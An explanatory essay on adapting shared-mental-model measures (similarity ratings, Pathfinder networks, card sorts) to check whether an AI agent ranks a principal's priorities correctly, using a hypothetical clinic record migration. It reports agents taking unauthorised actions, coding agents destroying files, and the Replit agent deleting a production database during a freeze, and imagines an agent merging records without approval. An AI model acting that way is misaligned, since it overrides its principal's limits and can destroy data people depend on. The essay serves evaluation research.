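# Testing whether an AI understands a task as its principal does, with methods from shared mental model research

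## What does it mean for two parties to share an understanding of a task?

A shared mental model is the overlap in how people who work together understand their task and one another. Psychologists have studied this overlap for about three decades by asking each member of a team, such as a combat team or a flight crew, how the parts of the job relate to one another, and comparing the answers. The same comparison is now of interest for AI agents, which are AI systems that act on their own, for example by editing files or sending messages, to pursue a goal someone else has set. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. A principal who could compare the agent's understanding of a task with their own before the work began would have some warning of where the two might differ.

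An agent and its principal might understand a task differently because the agent can accept an instruction in full and still weigh its parts differently from the person who gave it. People seldom state these weights when they give instructions in ordinary language. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that users delegate with short, under-specified requests, so the agent has to decide how to carry them out and may complete them in a way the user never intended. Users also rarely list what is off-limits, according to *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026). In one of its examples, four coding agents received the same request to tidy up. Each kept a different set of files, and three of the four destroyed an old configuration file.

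In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI agents take actions their principal has not authorised. Each of their 286 tasks, developed from 44 real cases, specified the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions were unauthorised. The agent took at least one unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, including some in which it completed the task. The overall rate was almost the same at the higher reasoning-effort setting (19.1%) as at the lower one (19.3%). These results do not isolate misunderstanding, since an agent might represent a boundary correctly and cross it anyway, but they do show that completing a task is poor evidence of a shared understanding of it.

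### A weekend at a clinic

Imagine a clinic that is moving to a new record system. Its manager gives an AI agent one weekend to clean the patient records and migrate them. The instructions come down to eight task concepts:

| Task concept | What the manager means by it |
|---|---|
| Keep every record | No patient's record goes missing in the move |
| Merge duplicates | Two records for one patient become one |
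| Finish by Monday | The new system works when the clinic opens |
| Keep bookings running | Patients can make and change appointments all weekend |
| Protect personal data | Only authorised staff and systems see patient details |
| Log each change | Every edit leaves an entry that staff can trace and reverse |
| Ask before deleting | The agent gets the manager's approval before it removes anything |
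| Limit cost | Computing and staff time stay within the budget |

The manager and the agent have both accepted all eight concepts, but the list doesn't settle which one takes priority when two conflict. Late on Saturday, the agent finds 300 pairs of records that look like duplicates, some with different allergies entered for apparently the same patient. Merging a pair means deleting one record, and the manager is asleep. If the agent waits for approval, the migration will probably run past Monday morning. An agent that ranks the deadline above approval merges all 300 pairs. The manager would have tolerated a late opening, but would be horrified to lose the record of a penicillin allergy.

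The manager and the agent could also agree on the ranking but differ on how the parts of the task depend on one another. The manager wants logging to work before any merging starts, because the log makes a merge reversible. An agent could treat the log as a report to write at the end. Task understanding therefore has to cover the task's goals, their order of priority, and the dependencies among its parts.

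### Where the idea of a shared model comes from

A mental model is a person's organised knowledge of how something works, which they use to explain and predict it. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, traces the notion to Kenneth Craik, who wrote of "small-scale models" of reality in 1943, and the theory to the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird in the early 1980s. Such models are simplifications, and people get by with faulty ones. The review gives the example of people whose faulty model of a calculator leads them to press the clear key many more times than they need to, but still lets them use the machine.

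According to DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas were the first to extend the idea of mental models from individuals to teams, in 1990. They wanted to explain why members of expert teams coordinate smoothly while saying very little. Their best-known statement of the idea is in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993). The proposed mechanism is that members whose models overlap form the same expectations about what will happen next and what each of them will need, so one can supply what another needs before anyone asks. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, add that this matters most when a team has to adapt fast, because it has no time to discuss strategy.

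An agent working on a Saturday night is in a similar position for a different reason. It has time to talk, but nobody is available. It has to handle the 300 pairs using the information it already has.

Early theorists proposed that each team member holds as many as four mental models, covering the task, the equipment, the teammates and how the team interacts. Later writers mostly combine these into two. Knowledge of the task, or taskwork, covers procedures, equipment, constraints and likely contingencies. Knowledge of the team, or teamwork, covers roles, responsibilities, dependencies between members and the flow of information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* defines the two in similar terms. The division has some empirical support. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) measured the two kinds of model separately in 56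 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a combat simulator, and found that greater overlap in either kind was associated with better performance.

At the clinic, task knowledge includes the fact that the booking system reads from the old record tables, while team knowledge includes the manager sleeping at night and the receptionist having no authority to approve deletions. The goals, priorities and dependencies that make up task understanding are mainly task knowledge, but "ask before deleting" involves both kinds, since an agent must know whom to ask and when. Such rules seem to matter in practice. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 14.0% of runs where the agent consulted the principal before completing the task, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This is only an association, and agents that ask may differ in other ways from agents that do not.

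*Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes a team's mental model, which is lasting and which members bring to the task, from its situation model, which they form during the task and revise as events unfold. A test before deployment can measure only the mental model. It might show how an agent generally treats conflicting duplicates, but not how the agent will interpret what it finds on Saturday, or how far its understanding and the manager's will diverge as the work proceeds.

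### Agreeing and being right

Similarity is how closely two models match each other. Accuracy is how closely a model matches the facts or an expert's model. Two models can match completely and still be wrong. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* quotes Cooke's warning that the members of a team could all have similar knowledge and all be wrong. Suppose the manager and the agent both believe that the old system's export includes patients who have left the clinic, when it doesn't. Their answers to every question about the export would match, but on Monday several thousand records would be missing. If the agent had checked the export and found the gap, its answers would have differed from the manager's, and the manager should have welcomed the difference.

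Researchers have not settled whether a shared understanding must also be accurate. The usual definition includes accuracy, describing knowledge that lets team members form *accurate* explanations and expectations of the task. Some later researchers define a shared model only by how far two people's answers agree. Agreement is enough for some matters, such as which side people keep to when they pass each other in a corridor. But two parties can agree and still be wrong about what an export file contains, or about much of what the law requires for personal data.

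Priorities are a harder case. There is a standard for judging accuracy about the export file, but whether a late opening is worse than an unchecked merge depends, within the law, only on what the manager wants. An agent's ranking can therefore be accurate only by being similar to the manager's. When two members of a flight crew disagree, either may be the one who should give way, but when an agent and its principal disagree about what matters most, the agent is wrong. The manager may not know their own ranking until a conflict forces them to choose, in which case the standard itself is uncertain.

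People are just as prone to hidden differences of this kind. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven members of a machine-learning research team. The members described times when everyone believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities or criteria for success slightly differently. These differences went unnoticed because nobody had disagreed aloud.

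### How much has to match

Sharing an understanding of a task doesn't require the agent to know everything the manager knows. Cooke and colleagues observe that the word "share" is ambiguous. Teammates can share a belief, in which case both have it, or share a dessert, in which case each has a part. Teams share knowledge in both ways. A nurse and a surgeon need some knowledge in common, but the nurse doesn't need to know everything the surgeon knows, only to have knowledge compatible with it. Complete overlap might even do harm, because teams are given tasks that are too large for one person, and because people who all think alike are prone to groupthink.

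Stout and colleagues speculate that a shared understanding requires each member to know what information a teammate needs from them, and at what point in the task. Their example is a fighter aircraft with a pilot and an officer who runs the radar. The pilot needs to know when the radar screen lacks a crucial piece of flight information, in order to pass it on to the officer, but doesn't need to know in detail how the radar works.

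The same reasoning works fairly well for deciding what the clinic's manager and the agent need to share. The manager doesn't need to know about character encodings, and the agent doesn't need to know why Tuesday appointments fill up first. They do need to agree that no merge happens before there is a working log, and on what to sacrifice if the deadline threatens the records, because in those cases one party's actions affect something the other cares about. A test that scored overlap across everything either of them knew would penalize harmless differences. This is a reason to test on a short list of concepts, but whoever writes the list decides in advance what needs to be shared. *Reflections on shared cognition* (Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 2001), written by founders of the field, still listed what must be shared, what "shared" means and how to measure it among the fundamental questions that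 remained.

### Eliciting, representing, comparing

Methods for measuring shared models differ a good deal, and *Team mental models* (2000), a review of these methods, found no clear best one. But all of them must address the same three steps, which DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus set out.

The first step is elicitation, in which the researcher gets each respondent to reveal the content of their model. Ideally, a thorough analysis has already identified the task's essential elements, which at the clinic are the eight concepts. The respondent may then rate how closely each pair of concepts is related (eight concepts make 28 pairs), sort the concepts into groups, arrange them in a map or a sequence, or answer questions on a fixed scale.

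The researcher then has to represent how the pieces of that content connect. Suppose the manager and the agent each rate the importance of the eight concepts, and both answer "extremely" eight times. They agree perfectly, but the manager learns nothing about the 300 pairs, because such ratings record the level of each concept and leave out how the concepts are organised. Rating pairs of concepts can produce a network, in which "merge duplicates" might sit next to "ask before deleting" for the manager and next to "finish by Monday" for the agent. Even a network doesn't show which of two linked concepts takes priority when they conflict, so the researcher also needs to ask both parties to rank the concepts or choose between them.

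The last step is to compare the mental models. Researchers may compare two networks by the proportion of links that appear in both, and two sets of ratings by a correlation or a distance. In a team of six, they must also decide how to combine many individual models into one figure for the group. This isn't necessary with one principal and one agent, because there is only one pair to compare.

The result is a model of the respondent's mental model, and it covers only what the researcher thought to ask about. If the old system keeps clinical notes in a free-text field that nobody put on the list, comparing the eight concepts will not reveal that the agent is going to drop that field. Asking can also change what is being measured, by drawing the respondent's attention to something they had not considered. For example, rating "ask before deleting" against seven other concepts reminds the agent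 to ask, and it may not get that reminder on Saturday night.

### What "understanding" means for an AI

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research use "understand" operationally, to refer to the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces in relation to the team's context. They say they don't mean to imply humanlike comprehension. An even narrower definition is enough for a test that asks questions and sets tasks. Under that definition, an AI's understanding of a task is whatever its answers and actions show about goals, priorities and dependencies, whether or not anything inside the system resembles a human mental model.

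Cooke and colleagues took much the same approach to people. They assumed little about the form knowledge takes in the head, only that it shows in behaviour, from which a researcher can approximate it. But there is at least some reason to expect that the knowledge behind a person's questionnaire answers also guides how they do the task, whereas researchers must establish this for an AI.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 695 documented incidents. The agent later reported that it had acted without permission, and it mentioned the freeze. That report cannot show what the agent would have answered before the deletion, but it might well have scored full marks on a questionnaire that asked only whether the freeze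 was in force.

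## How do similarity ratings show whether two people organise a task alike?

An agent can correctly answer that a freeze is in force without connecting the freeze to anything else in its instructions. Similarity ratings test for those connections. A researcher takes every pair of task concepts and asks each respondent to rate how related the two are on a numerical scale. Comparing two respondents' ratings shows where they organise the task differently.

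Similarity ratings don't require respondents to describe their own mental models. Schvaneveldt, Durso and Dearholt (1989), in *Network Structures in Proximity Data*, discuss an earlier study in which people drew the links between concepts themselves. They object that this assumes people can inspect their own knowledge and report how it is arranged. Rating one pair of concepts at a time requires much less introspection.

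### From a task analysis to a grid of numbers

The concepts come from a task analysis, which usually means interviewing people who know the job well. Munoz Galvez notes in *Mental Models and the Acquisition of a Complex Skill* (2014) that this takes considerable effort because researchers have to build a new measure for each specialised task.

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes a typical procedure. The researchers drew eight concepts from three experienced players and the technical documents for a flight combat game, among them "find the enemy", "avoid enemy fire" and "protect your teammate". Students practised the game in pairs, then each filled in a grid with the concepts along the top and down the side, rating every pair of concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related) without speaking to their partner. Letting the students name their own concepts might have been more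 realistic, but two people who name different concepts are hard to compare.

Each of n concepts pairs with n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 ratings, so the clinic's eight concepts require 28.

Before comparing two respondents, a researcher can check whether each one's ratings are internally consistent. *Pathfinder Networks*, a guide to software for analysing such ratings, describes a coherence score that measures this. The score is based on the assumption that two concepts with similar relationships to all the others should also be similar to each other. In a study of physics knowledge, coherence rose with expertise. A score below 0.15 may mean that the respondent didn't take the exercise seriously or didn't understand the concepts. If an agent scored that low, the clinic's manager would have a reason not to compare its ratings with their own. A high score would show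 only that the agent's ratings were consistent, and they might still be nothing like the manager's.

### Correlating the two sets of ratings

Four of the clinic's concepts are enough for an example that can be worked by hand: keep every record (K), merge duplicates (M), ask before deleting (A) and finish by the Monday deadline (D). Suppose the manager and the agent rate the six possible pairs as follows. A deviation is how far a rating is from that respondent's own average, which is 4 for both.

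| Pair | Manager's rating | Agent's rating | Manager's deviation | Agent's deviation | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K–M | 6 | 5 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| K–A | 7 | 2 | +3 | −2 | −6 |
| K–D | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| M–A | 5 | 1 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| M–D | 3 | 7 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| A–D | 2 | 5 | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The simplest comparison is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. It divides the sum of the products by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together:

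r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The products add up to −12, and the squared deviations add up to 28 for the manager and 24 for the agent. The correlation is therefore −12/√(28 × 24), or −0.46. The agent tends to give lower ratings to the pairs that the manager thinks are closely related. Because the formula uses each respondent's own average and spread, the correlation doesn't change if one of them gives higher numbers throughout.

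It is harder to tell whether the −0.46 arose by chance, because the usual significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, and the six ratings are not independent. Three of them involve K, so a respondent with an unusual idea of what "keep every record" means would probably rate all three differently.

The quadratic assignment procedure (QAP) deals with this by shuffling the concepts rather than the individual ratings. The researcher reassigns the concept labels on one grid, moving each row with its matching column so that all the ratings for a concept stay together. They recalculate the correlation for each relabelling and count how many results are at least as extreme as the original. Four concepts allow 24 labellings, including the original, and five of them give −0.46 or lower. A correlation this negative would occur about one time in five if the labels were arbitrary,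 so it is only weak evidence that the two respondents really are opposed. Eight concepts allow 40,320 labellings and a much finer test.

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* points out that the "QAP correlation", which researchers often report as if it were a different measure of similarity, has the same value as the ordinary Pearson correlation. The QAP procedure adds only the significance test.

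A principal needs more than better-than-chance agreement, because a single coefficient averages over all the pairs and some matter more to the principal than others. Suppose the manager rated all 28 pairs, using each point of the scale four times, and the agent gave the same ratings except that it gave a 2 to one pair the manager had rated 7. The correlation would be 0.89, which is high. But if that pair was "keep every record" and "ask before deleting", the agent might still merge all 300 pairs of records on Saturday night.

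### Turning ratings into a map or a network

Researchers use two methods to look for the structure behind the ratings. The first, multidimensional scaling, places the concepts as points in a space with few dimensions, so that concepts rated as similar lie close together. The researcher then interprets the dimensions. At the clinic, one dimension might run from protecting patients to saving time. To compare two people, researchers can measure the weight each gives to each dimension, or the distance between them in the space. The method shows broad contrasts well, but it doesn't identify particular links between concepts.

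One way to turn the ratings into a network is to connect every pair rated above some cut-off. With a cut-off of 4, the manager's network would be a triangle of K, M and A, with the deadline connected to nothing. Schvaneveldt and colleagues object that a fixed cut-off ignores how the links stand relative to one another. Their Pathfinder algorithm instead compares each direct link with the indirect routes between the same two concepts.

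Pathfinder works with distances, so the researcher first converts the similarity ratings so that higher ratings become shorter distances. The formula in *Pathfinder Networks* is the highest rating plus the lowest, minus the rating being converted. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rating of 7 becomes a distance of 1, and a rating of 2 becomes a distance of 6.

At this stage every concept is linked directly to every other. For each link, the algorithm finds the longest step on every indirect path between the same two concepts. It drops the link if every step on at least one of these paths is shorter than the direct link. If the longest step on the best indirect path is the same length as the direct link, the link stays.

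For example, the manager's rating of 5 for merging and asking gives a distance of 3. The path from merging to asking through "keep every record" has steps of 2 and 1. Both are shorter than 3, so the direct link is removed. The table shows the result for all six pairs. Its "detour" columns give the longest step on the best indirect path.

| Pair | Manager: direct | Manager: detour | Manager: result | Agent: direct | Agent: detour | Agent: result |
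|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K–M | 2 | 3 | keep | 3 | 4 | keep |
| K–A | 1 | 3 | keep | 6 | 3 | drop |
| K–D | 7 | 5 | drop | 4 | 3 | drop |
| M–A | 3 | 2 | drop | 7 | 3 | drop |
| M–D | 5 | 6 | keep | 1 | 4 | keep |
| A–D | 6 | 5 | drop | 3 | 6 | keep |

The manager's network is a chain, A–K–M–D. The agent's is also a chain, but in the order K–M–D–A.

Judging a path by its longest step is a special case of a more general rule. Schvaneveldt and colleagues define the length of a path with steps w₁ to wₖ as (w₁ʳ + … + wₖʳ)^(1/r). When r is 1, the length is the sum of the steps. As r grows, the longest step counts for more, and when r is infinite, the length equals the longest step. A second parameter, q, limits how many links an indirect path may have. When q is 1, no indirect paths are allowed, so every link is kept. When q is n − 1, indirect paths can be any length. Setting r to infinity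 and q to n − 1 gives the sparsest network, and the table uses these settings.

Setting r to 1 adds up the steps in a path, which assumes that a distance of 6 is twice a distance of 3, and few people use a rating scale that precisely. Setting r to infinity uses only the longest step, which depends only on the order of the ratings. *JPathfinder 1.0*, a guide to a version of the software, therefore recommends infinity for ordinal data of this kind. The choice matters here because with r at 1, the manager's network would keep all six links and the agent's would keep five, so the two would look nearly identical.

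### Comparing the networks

The usual index of how similar two Pathfinder networks are is C, for closeness. For each concept, the researcher lists its neighbours in each network, meaning the concepts directly linked to it. The researcher divides the number of neighbours that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one, and averages the results over all the concepts.

| Concept | Manager's neighbours | Agent's neighbours | Overlap |
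|---|---|---|---|
| K | M, A | M | 1/2 |
| M | K, D | K, D | 2/2 |
| A | K | D | 0/2 |
| D | M | M, A | 1/2 |

The four overlaps are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, so C is 0.5.

According to *Pathfinder Networks*, nobody has worked out what values of C to expect by chance, so the software uses a simpler index, S. This is the number of links that appear in both networks divided by the number that appear in at least one. The manager's and the agent's networks share two of their four links (K–M and M–D), so S is also 0.5. Two random networks with three links each on these four concepts would share at least two links half the time, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence of agreement.

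For the same twelve ratings, the correlation still suggests opposition while C suggests partial agreement. The pair M–D accounts for some of the difference. The manager rated merging and the deadline 3 and the agent rated them 7, which lowers the correlation. But both networks link the two concepts, so C counts the pair as agreement. This link is the agent's strongest. It appears in the manager's network only because the algorithm, at these settings, always connects every concept to the rest, directly or through other concepts, and 3 is the highest rating the manager gave to any pair involving the deadline.

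The networks don't show the disagreement about merging and asking (M–A) at all. The manager rated the pair 5 and the agent rated it 1, but neither network has a link between them. The manager's network leaves it out because merging and asking each have a stronger link to keeping records. This loss matters to the clinic because the agent will have to decide on Saturday whether merging calls for asking. A principal should keep the ratings as well as the networks.

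Cooke and colleagues give a similar example of an imaginary pilot and navigator who rate five flight terms. The pilot's and navigator's networks share two of nine links, a similarity of 0.22, but their ratings correlate at −0.22. Such disagreements between the two measures may be less common in practice. Lim and Klein (2006) found that the two kinds of index gave very similar results, which is why *Evaluating shared mental model measures* used the plain correlation.

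The zero in the table is probably the most useful result for someone deciding whether to let the agent start work. The manager links asking only to keeping records, as if approval exists to stop records from disappearing. The agent links asking only to the deadline, as if approval were an item in the schedule, and so might well skip it when time runs short. The manager can address this before the weekend, for example by adding that approval is there to protect the records and that the deadline never overrides it. The manager could not have worked out which instruction to add from −0.46 or 0.5.

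### The study that set the pattern

Much of the later research follows *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, by John Mathieu and colleagues, which studied 56 pairs of undergraduates in a combat flight simulator. Each student filled in the grids alone, one for the task and one for the team, and the researchers compared the partners' grids with a network-based algorithm. They then looked at how the pairs worked together and how well they did on their missions. Munoz Galvez notes that raters scored the teamwork.

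Pairs with more similar models performed better on their missions and also worked together better. Teamwork fully mediated the link between similarity and performance, meaning that similarity had no further connection with performance once the researchers took teamwork into account.

The ratings related to what the pairs did afterwards, which is encouraging for using ratings as an early warning. The result carries over less easily to an agent working alone. The students were flying together and could adjust to each other from moment to moment. At the clinic the manager is asleep, so there is very little coordination for a shared model to improve. A shared understanding could help there only by changing what the agent decides on its own, and a study of two people in constant contact could not test that.

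There is also some doubt about the result for task models. Cooke and colleagues, who cited the study before its publication, reported that similarity was related to performance for team models but not for task models. The published version reports a positive relationship for both. The task-model result matters most here because goals, priorities and dependencies are mostly task knowledge, so it would be unwise to rely much on this study alone.

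The pattern was less simple in a later workplace study. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared data from 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records for 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared model they measured had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency. The two kinds did predict both outcomes in combination, so the effect of sharing one depended on the other. Controllers' work is very different from a student flight game, and official records are a less precise measure than a mission score. But a principal could not assume from these results that a higher similarity score means a safer operation.

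### Too many pairs

The number of ratings grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts. Twenty concepts need 190 ratings, and 30 need 435. *Pathfinder Quick Guide* puts the practical limit at 20 to 30 terms. The Pathfinder software also offers a format in which the respondent sees one concept at the centre of a target and places the others nearer or further away. This turned out not to be quicker, contrary to what the developers expected, but experts tend to prefer it.

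An AI agent could rate 435 pairs without getting bored, but the manager has to rate the same pairs, and careless ratings from the manager would spoil the standard for judging the agent. The manager's patience therefore limits how much of a task the method can cover. A clinic with 60 important rules would have to leave most of them out or combine several into one concept, and a concept like "protect personal data" is already broad.

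Cooke and colleagues suggest finding out in advance which pairs are most diagnostic and asking only about those. They meant this for measuring a team's changing view of a situation during the work, but it would also suit a busy manager. It works better with the correlation than with the network, because Pathfinder treats a missing rating as an infinite distance. If a researcher leaves out the pair "log each change" and "merge duplicates", the network can never show a link between them.

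### What does "related" mean?

More basically, the instructions don't define "related". Two parts of a task can be related because one depends on the other, because they happen at the same time, because they serve the same purpose or because they interfere with each other. Schvaneveldt and colleagues treat similarity, relatedness and psychological distance as closely related ideas about what belongs together in someone's mind. They acknowledge that using a network without interpreting its links means assuming that its structure corresponds to psychologically meaningful relations. That assumption may be reasonable in a general study of how people organise knowledge, but it is harder to justify when testing whether an agent will ask before it deletes something.

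The agent's rating of 5 for asking and the deadline could mean that it treats approval as a formality to fit into the schedule. It could also mean that the agent has noticed that waiting for approval might delay the opening, which is true and which the manager would be glad it had noticed. The manager's 2 is just as ambiguous. It might mean that the deadline has no bearing on whether to ask, or only that the manager hasn't thought about what happens if the agent needs an answer at midnight. The ratings, the networks and both indices would be the same in each case.

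A single rating per pair also can't show the direction of a relationship. The manager wants logging to work before merging starts, but a rating of 7 for "log each change" and "merge duplicates" fits the opposite order equally well. Pathfinder can handle one-way links, so a researcher could ask how far merging depends on logging and then how far logging depends on merging. That would double the ratings for the clinic's eight concepts from 28 to 56.

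Researchers could also ask a narrower question than how related two concepts are, such as "how far does doing the first safely depend on the second?" Both respondents would then be answering the same question. But their answers would cover only that relation, and researchers would need another full set of ratings to find out which concepts the agent sees as conflicting.

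## What do card sorts and concept maps add?

Rating every pair among 60 concepts would take 1,770 judgments, far more than the clinic's manager would make carefully. Sorting 60 cards into piles takes about 60 judgments, so card sorts let a researcher cover more of a task. Concept maps, in which respondents arrange or connect the concepts, can record what similarity ratings leave out, such as which step comes first and what leads to what.

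### Sorting the cards

*Applying after-action reviews to child and family teams*, a plan for a study in child welfare services, describes two versions of the card sort. In an open sort, respondents create and label their own categories, while in a closed sort the researcher supplies the categories.

Suppose the manager does an open sort of the clinic's eight concepts. She puts keeping records, protecting data, logging and asking in a pile labelled "safeguards", merging in a pile by itself labelled "the risky part", and the deadline, bookings and cost in a pile labelled "running the clinic". The agent makes the same pile for running the clinic, but groups keeping, merging and logging as "record handling", and protecting and asking as "permissions". Unlike the similarity ratings, the labels give the manager a hint of what each respondent thought the concepts had in common.

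A sort is quick because placing one card settles several pairs at once. When the manager adds "ask before deleting" to a pile of three, that links it to all three. But each card can go in only one pile, so the manager can't show that merging relates to both the safeguards and the deadline. This loss may be tolerable. *Validating a method for mapping managers mental models* (1995) compared a simple visual card sort with the repertory grid, a longer interview method in which people compare items on dimensions they name themselves. The card sort was quick to administer and gave a valid picture of how managers saw the competition in their industry.

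### Scoring two sorts

To compare two sorts, a researcher goes through every pair of cards and notes whether each respondent put them in the same pile. The table counts the results for the clinic's 28 pairs:

| Pairs | Manager | Agent | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep–log, protect–ask, deadline–bookings, deadline–cost, bookings–cost | together | together | 5 |
| keep–protect, keep–ask, protect–log, log–ask | together | apart | 4 |
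| keep–merge, merge–log | apart | together | 2 |
| All other pairs | apart | apart | 17 |

The Rand index is the proportion of pairs that both respondents put together or both left apart. Here it is (5 + 17)/28, or 0.79. This overstates how much they agree, because 17 of the 22 agreements are pairs that both left apart, and any two people who make several piles will leave most pairs apart. If the manager and the agent each made four piles of two, with no pair in common, they would still score 0.71.

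The Jaccard index leaves out pairs of cards that are separate in both sorts. It divides the number of pairs grouped together in both sorts by the number grouped together in at least one, which gives 5/11, or 0.45.

The adjusted Rand index instead subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. The manager put 9 of the 28 pairs together and the agent put 7 together. If the agent had dealt its cards at random into piles of the same sizes, it would have matched the manager on 9 × 7/28 pairs on average, or 2.25. The index compares the actual matches with that figure, taking the average of 9 and 7 as the maximum:

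(5 − 2.25)/(8 − 2.25) = 0.48

Identical sorts score 1, and random sorts average 0. Dealing the cards at random would produce five or more matches only about one time in 28, so the two sorts agree better than chance.

But three of the five matches come from the pile about running the clinic. Without the three concepts in that pile, the adjusted Rand index for the other five is −0.15, slightly worse than chance. The respectable overall score comes entirely from agreement about running the clinic, where a lost patient record was unlikely.

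The manager would learn more from which cards went together. The agent put the "asking" card with the "protecting data" card, under "permissions", which suggests that it thinks of approval as being about who may see patient details. It might ask before sending a record to a laboratory but merge 300 pairs without asking. Neither sort puts asking and merging together, so a manager who looked only at the matches would miss this.

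A closed sort could come closer to what the manager wants to know. The cards might name actions, such as "merge two records with different allergies", and the categories might be "do it without asking", "ask first" and "never do it". The proportion of cards that the manager and the agent put in the same category is easy to calculate, but the manager should also read the cards the agent misplaced. An agent that asks about a harmless merge wastes a few minutes, while one that merges records with different allergies without asking could hurt someone.

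### Surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses

People who already work together can sort the same cards quite differently. Nakarada-Kordic, Weller and colleagues recruited 20 complete surgical teams from two Auckland hospitals for *Assessing the similarity of mental models of operating room team members* (2016). Each team had two surgeons, two nurses, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic technician. Before each of two simulated emergency abdominal operations, every member read a case summary and sorted 20 task cards alone in a computer program called Momento. They put the tasks in order and assigned each one to the subteam (surgical, anaesthetic or nursing) they thought was primarily responsible for making sure it happened. This took 11 to 13 minutes on average.

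The researchers compared every pair of people in a team. To score agreement on when a task came in the sequence, they divided the difference between the positions the two people gave it by 19, the largest possible difference, and subtracted the result from 1. For responsibility, a pair scored 1 if they named the same subteam and 0 if they didn't. Agreement averaged 87% on order and 70% on responsibility.

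Like the Rand index, both figures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. Two people who ordered the cards at random would score about 65% on order, and two who picked subteams at random would score about 33% on responsibility. The teams' scores were therefore 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement on order and 55% of the way on responsibility, a smaller gap than the one between the raw percentages.

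The results for individual tasks are more worrying than the averages. In the operation for a stab wound, agreement on when to inform the intensive care unit was 57%, lower than random shuffling would give. Most surgeons put it at the start, while most of the nurses and anaesthetic staff put it in the second half. Agreement on who was responsible for checking the patient's position on the table was 38% in one operation and 39% in the other, because each subteam tended to name itself. In the stab-wound case, the surgical subteam claimed an average of nine tasks and the anaesthetic and nursing subteams claimed ten each, for a total of 29 claims on 20 tasks.

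Some of these disagreements may be artificial, since participants couldn't assign a task to two subteams, and some tasks may be shared. The study also didn't examine whether the answers were correct or whether teams that agreed operated better. But it shows that people can name three different owners for a routine task, and Nakarada-Kordic and colleagues point out that each person may then assume they can leave it to somebody else. The clinic's backup poses the same problem, because someone has to check on Friday night that it works. If the manager and the agent each think the other will do it, they could agree on how important the check is and when it should happen, and still start the migration without a working backup.

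### Card sorts before and after training

If a card sort reflects how someone understands a task, it should change as they learn more about the task. Smith-Jentsch, Campbell and colleagues (2001), in *Measuring teamwork mental models to support training needs assessment, development, and evaluation*, tested this with cards about teamwork. Higher-ranking navy personnel sorted the cards in ways closer to a model of expert team performance than lower-ranking personnel did. People of higher rank also sorted more like one another, as did people with more experience. In a second study, trainees spent an hour on a computer-based course designed to teach the expert model. Afterward, their sorts were closer to that model, more like other trainees' sorts, and more consistent.

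Trainee submarine officers sorted cards somewhat more like experts after a 12-week course. In Shobe and Fiore's *Similarity and Priority of the Submarine Officer of the Deck*, 50 trainees sorted 20 cards naming kinds of information available to the officer who controls the boat. The researchers coded each pair of cards as 1 if a trainee put them together and 0 otherwise, then correlated these codes with a composite of four experts' sorts. The average correlation rose from 0.28 before the course to 0.35 after it, compared with 0.43 for 40 experienced officers. Practice could account for some of the trainees' improvement, because no group sorted the cards twice without taking the course.

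The experienced officers' sorts correlated with one another at only 0.39 on average, while the same calculation for the clinic's manager and agent gives 0.49. The two sets of cards are too different for a strict comparison, but the officers' figure suggests that the manager shouldn't expect a near-perfect match from an open sort, even from someone competent. The agent's higher figure shouldn't reassure the manager, given where the agent put "ask before deleting".

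Piles don't show priority, so Shobe and Fiore also had everyone rank the 20 cards by importance. They collected rankings for shallow and deep water, with and without an enemy present. The trainees ranked several items differently from the experts, and some differences remained after the course. The clinic could similarly ask for one ranking for an ordinary Saturday and another for a Saturday when the migration is running late.

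Repeating the exercise also gets more out of the cards. Smith-Jentsch, Ricci and colleagues, in *Shaping Mental Models of the Scenario-based Training Process*, asked 17 navy instructors to lay out 33 cards in a line, following each card with the one most related to it. They did this up to four times, with breaks of at least 15 minutes. An algorithm then built a tree from the groups of cards that stayed together in every ordering and the smaller groups inside them. Unlike a set of piles, the tree can show groups within groups. Before a one-day workshop, one instructor's tree mixed ideas about running a training exercise with ideas about teamwork. Afterwards, the two sets of ideas were on separate branches.

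The expert tree in that study came from the person who developed and taught the workshop. A closer match to it shows that the instructors absorbed their teacher's scheme, but is little evidence that the scheme was right. This limitation matters less when testing whether an agent understands its manager's priorities, because the manager's view is the standard.

Card sorts change in response to teaching, which supports their use as a measure but also makes them easy to coach. A language model given the manager's categories in its instructions could reproduce them in a sort without necessarily acting on them.

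### Putting the steps in order

A sequence map is the simplest kind of concept map. Respondents arrange the concepts in the order the task requires, and the researcher counts the links that two maps share. A link joins one step to the next, so eight concepts have seven links. Two maps share a link if both put the same two steps next to each other in the same order, wherever the pair falls in the sequence.

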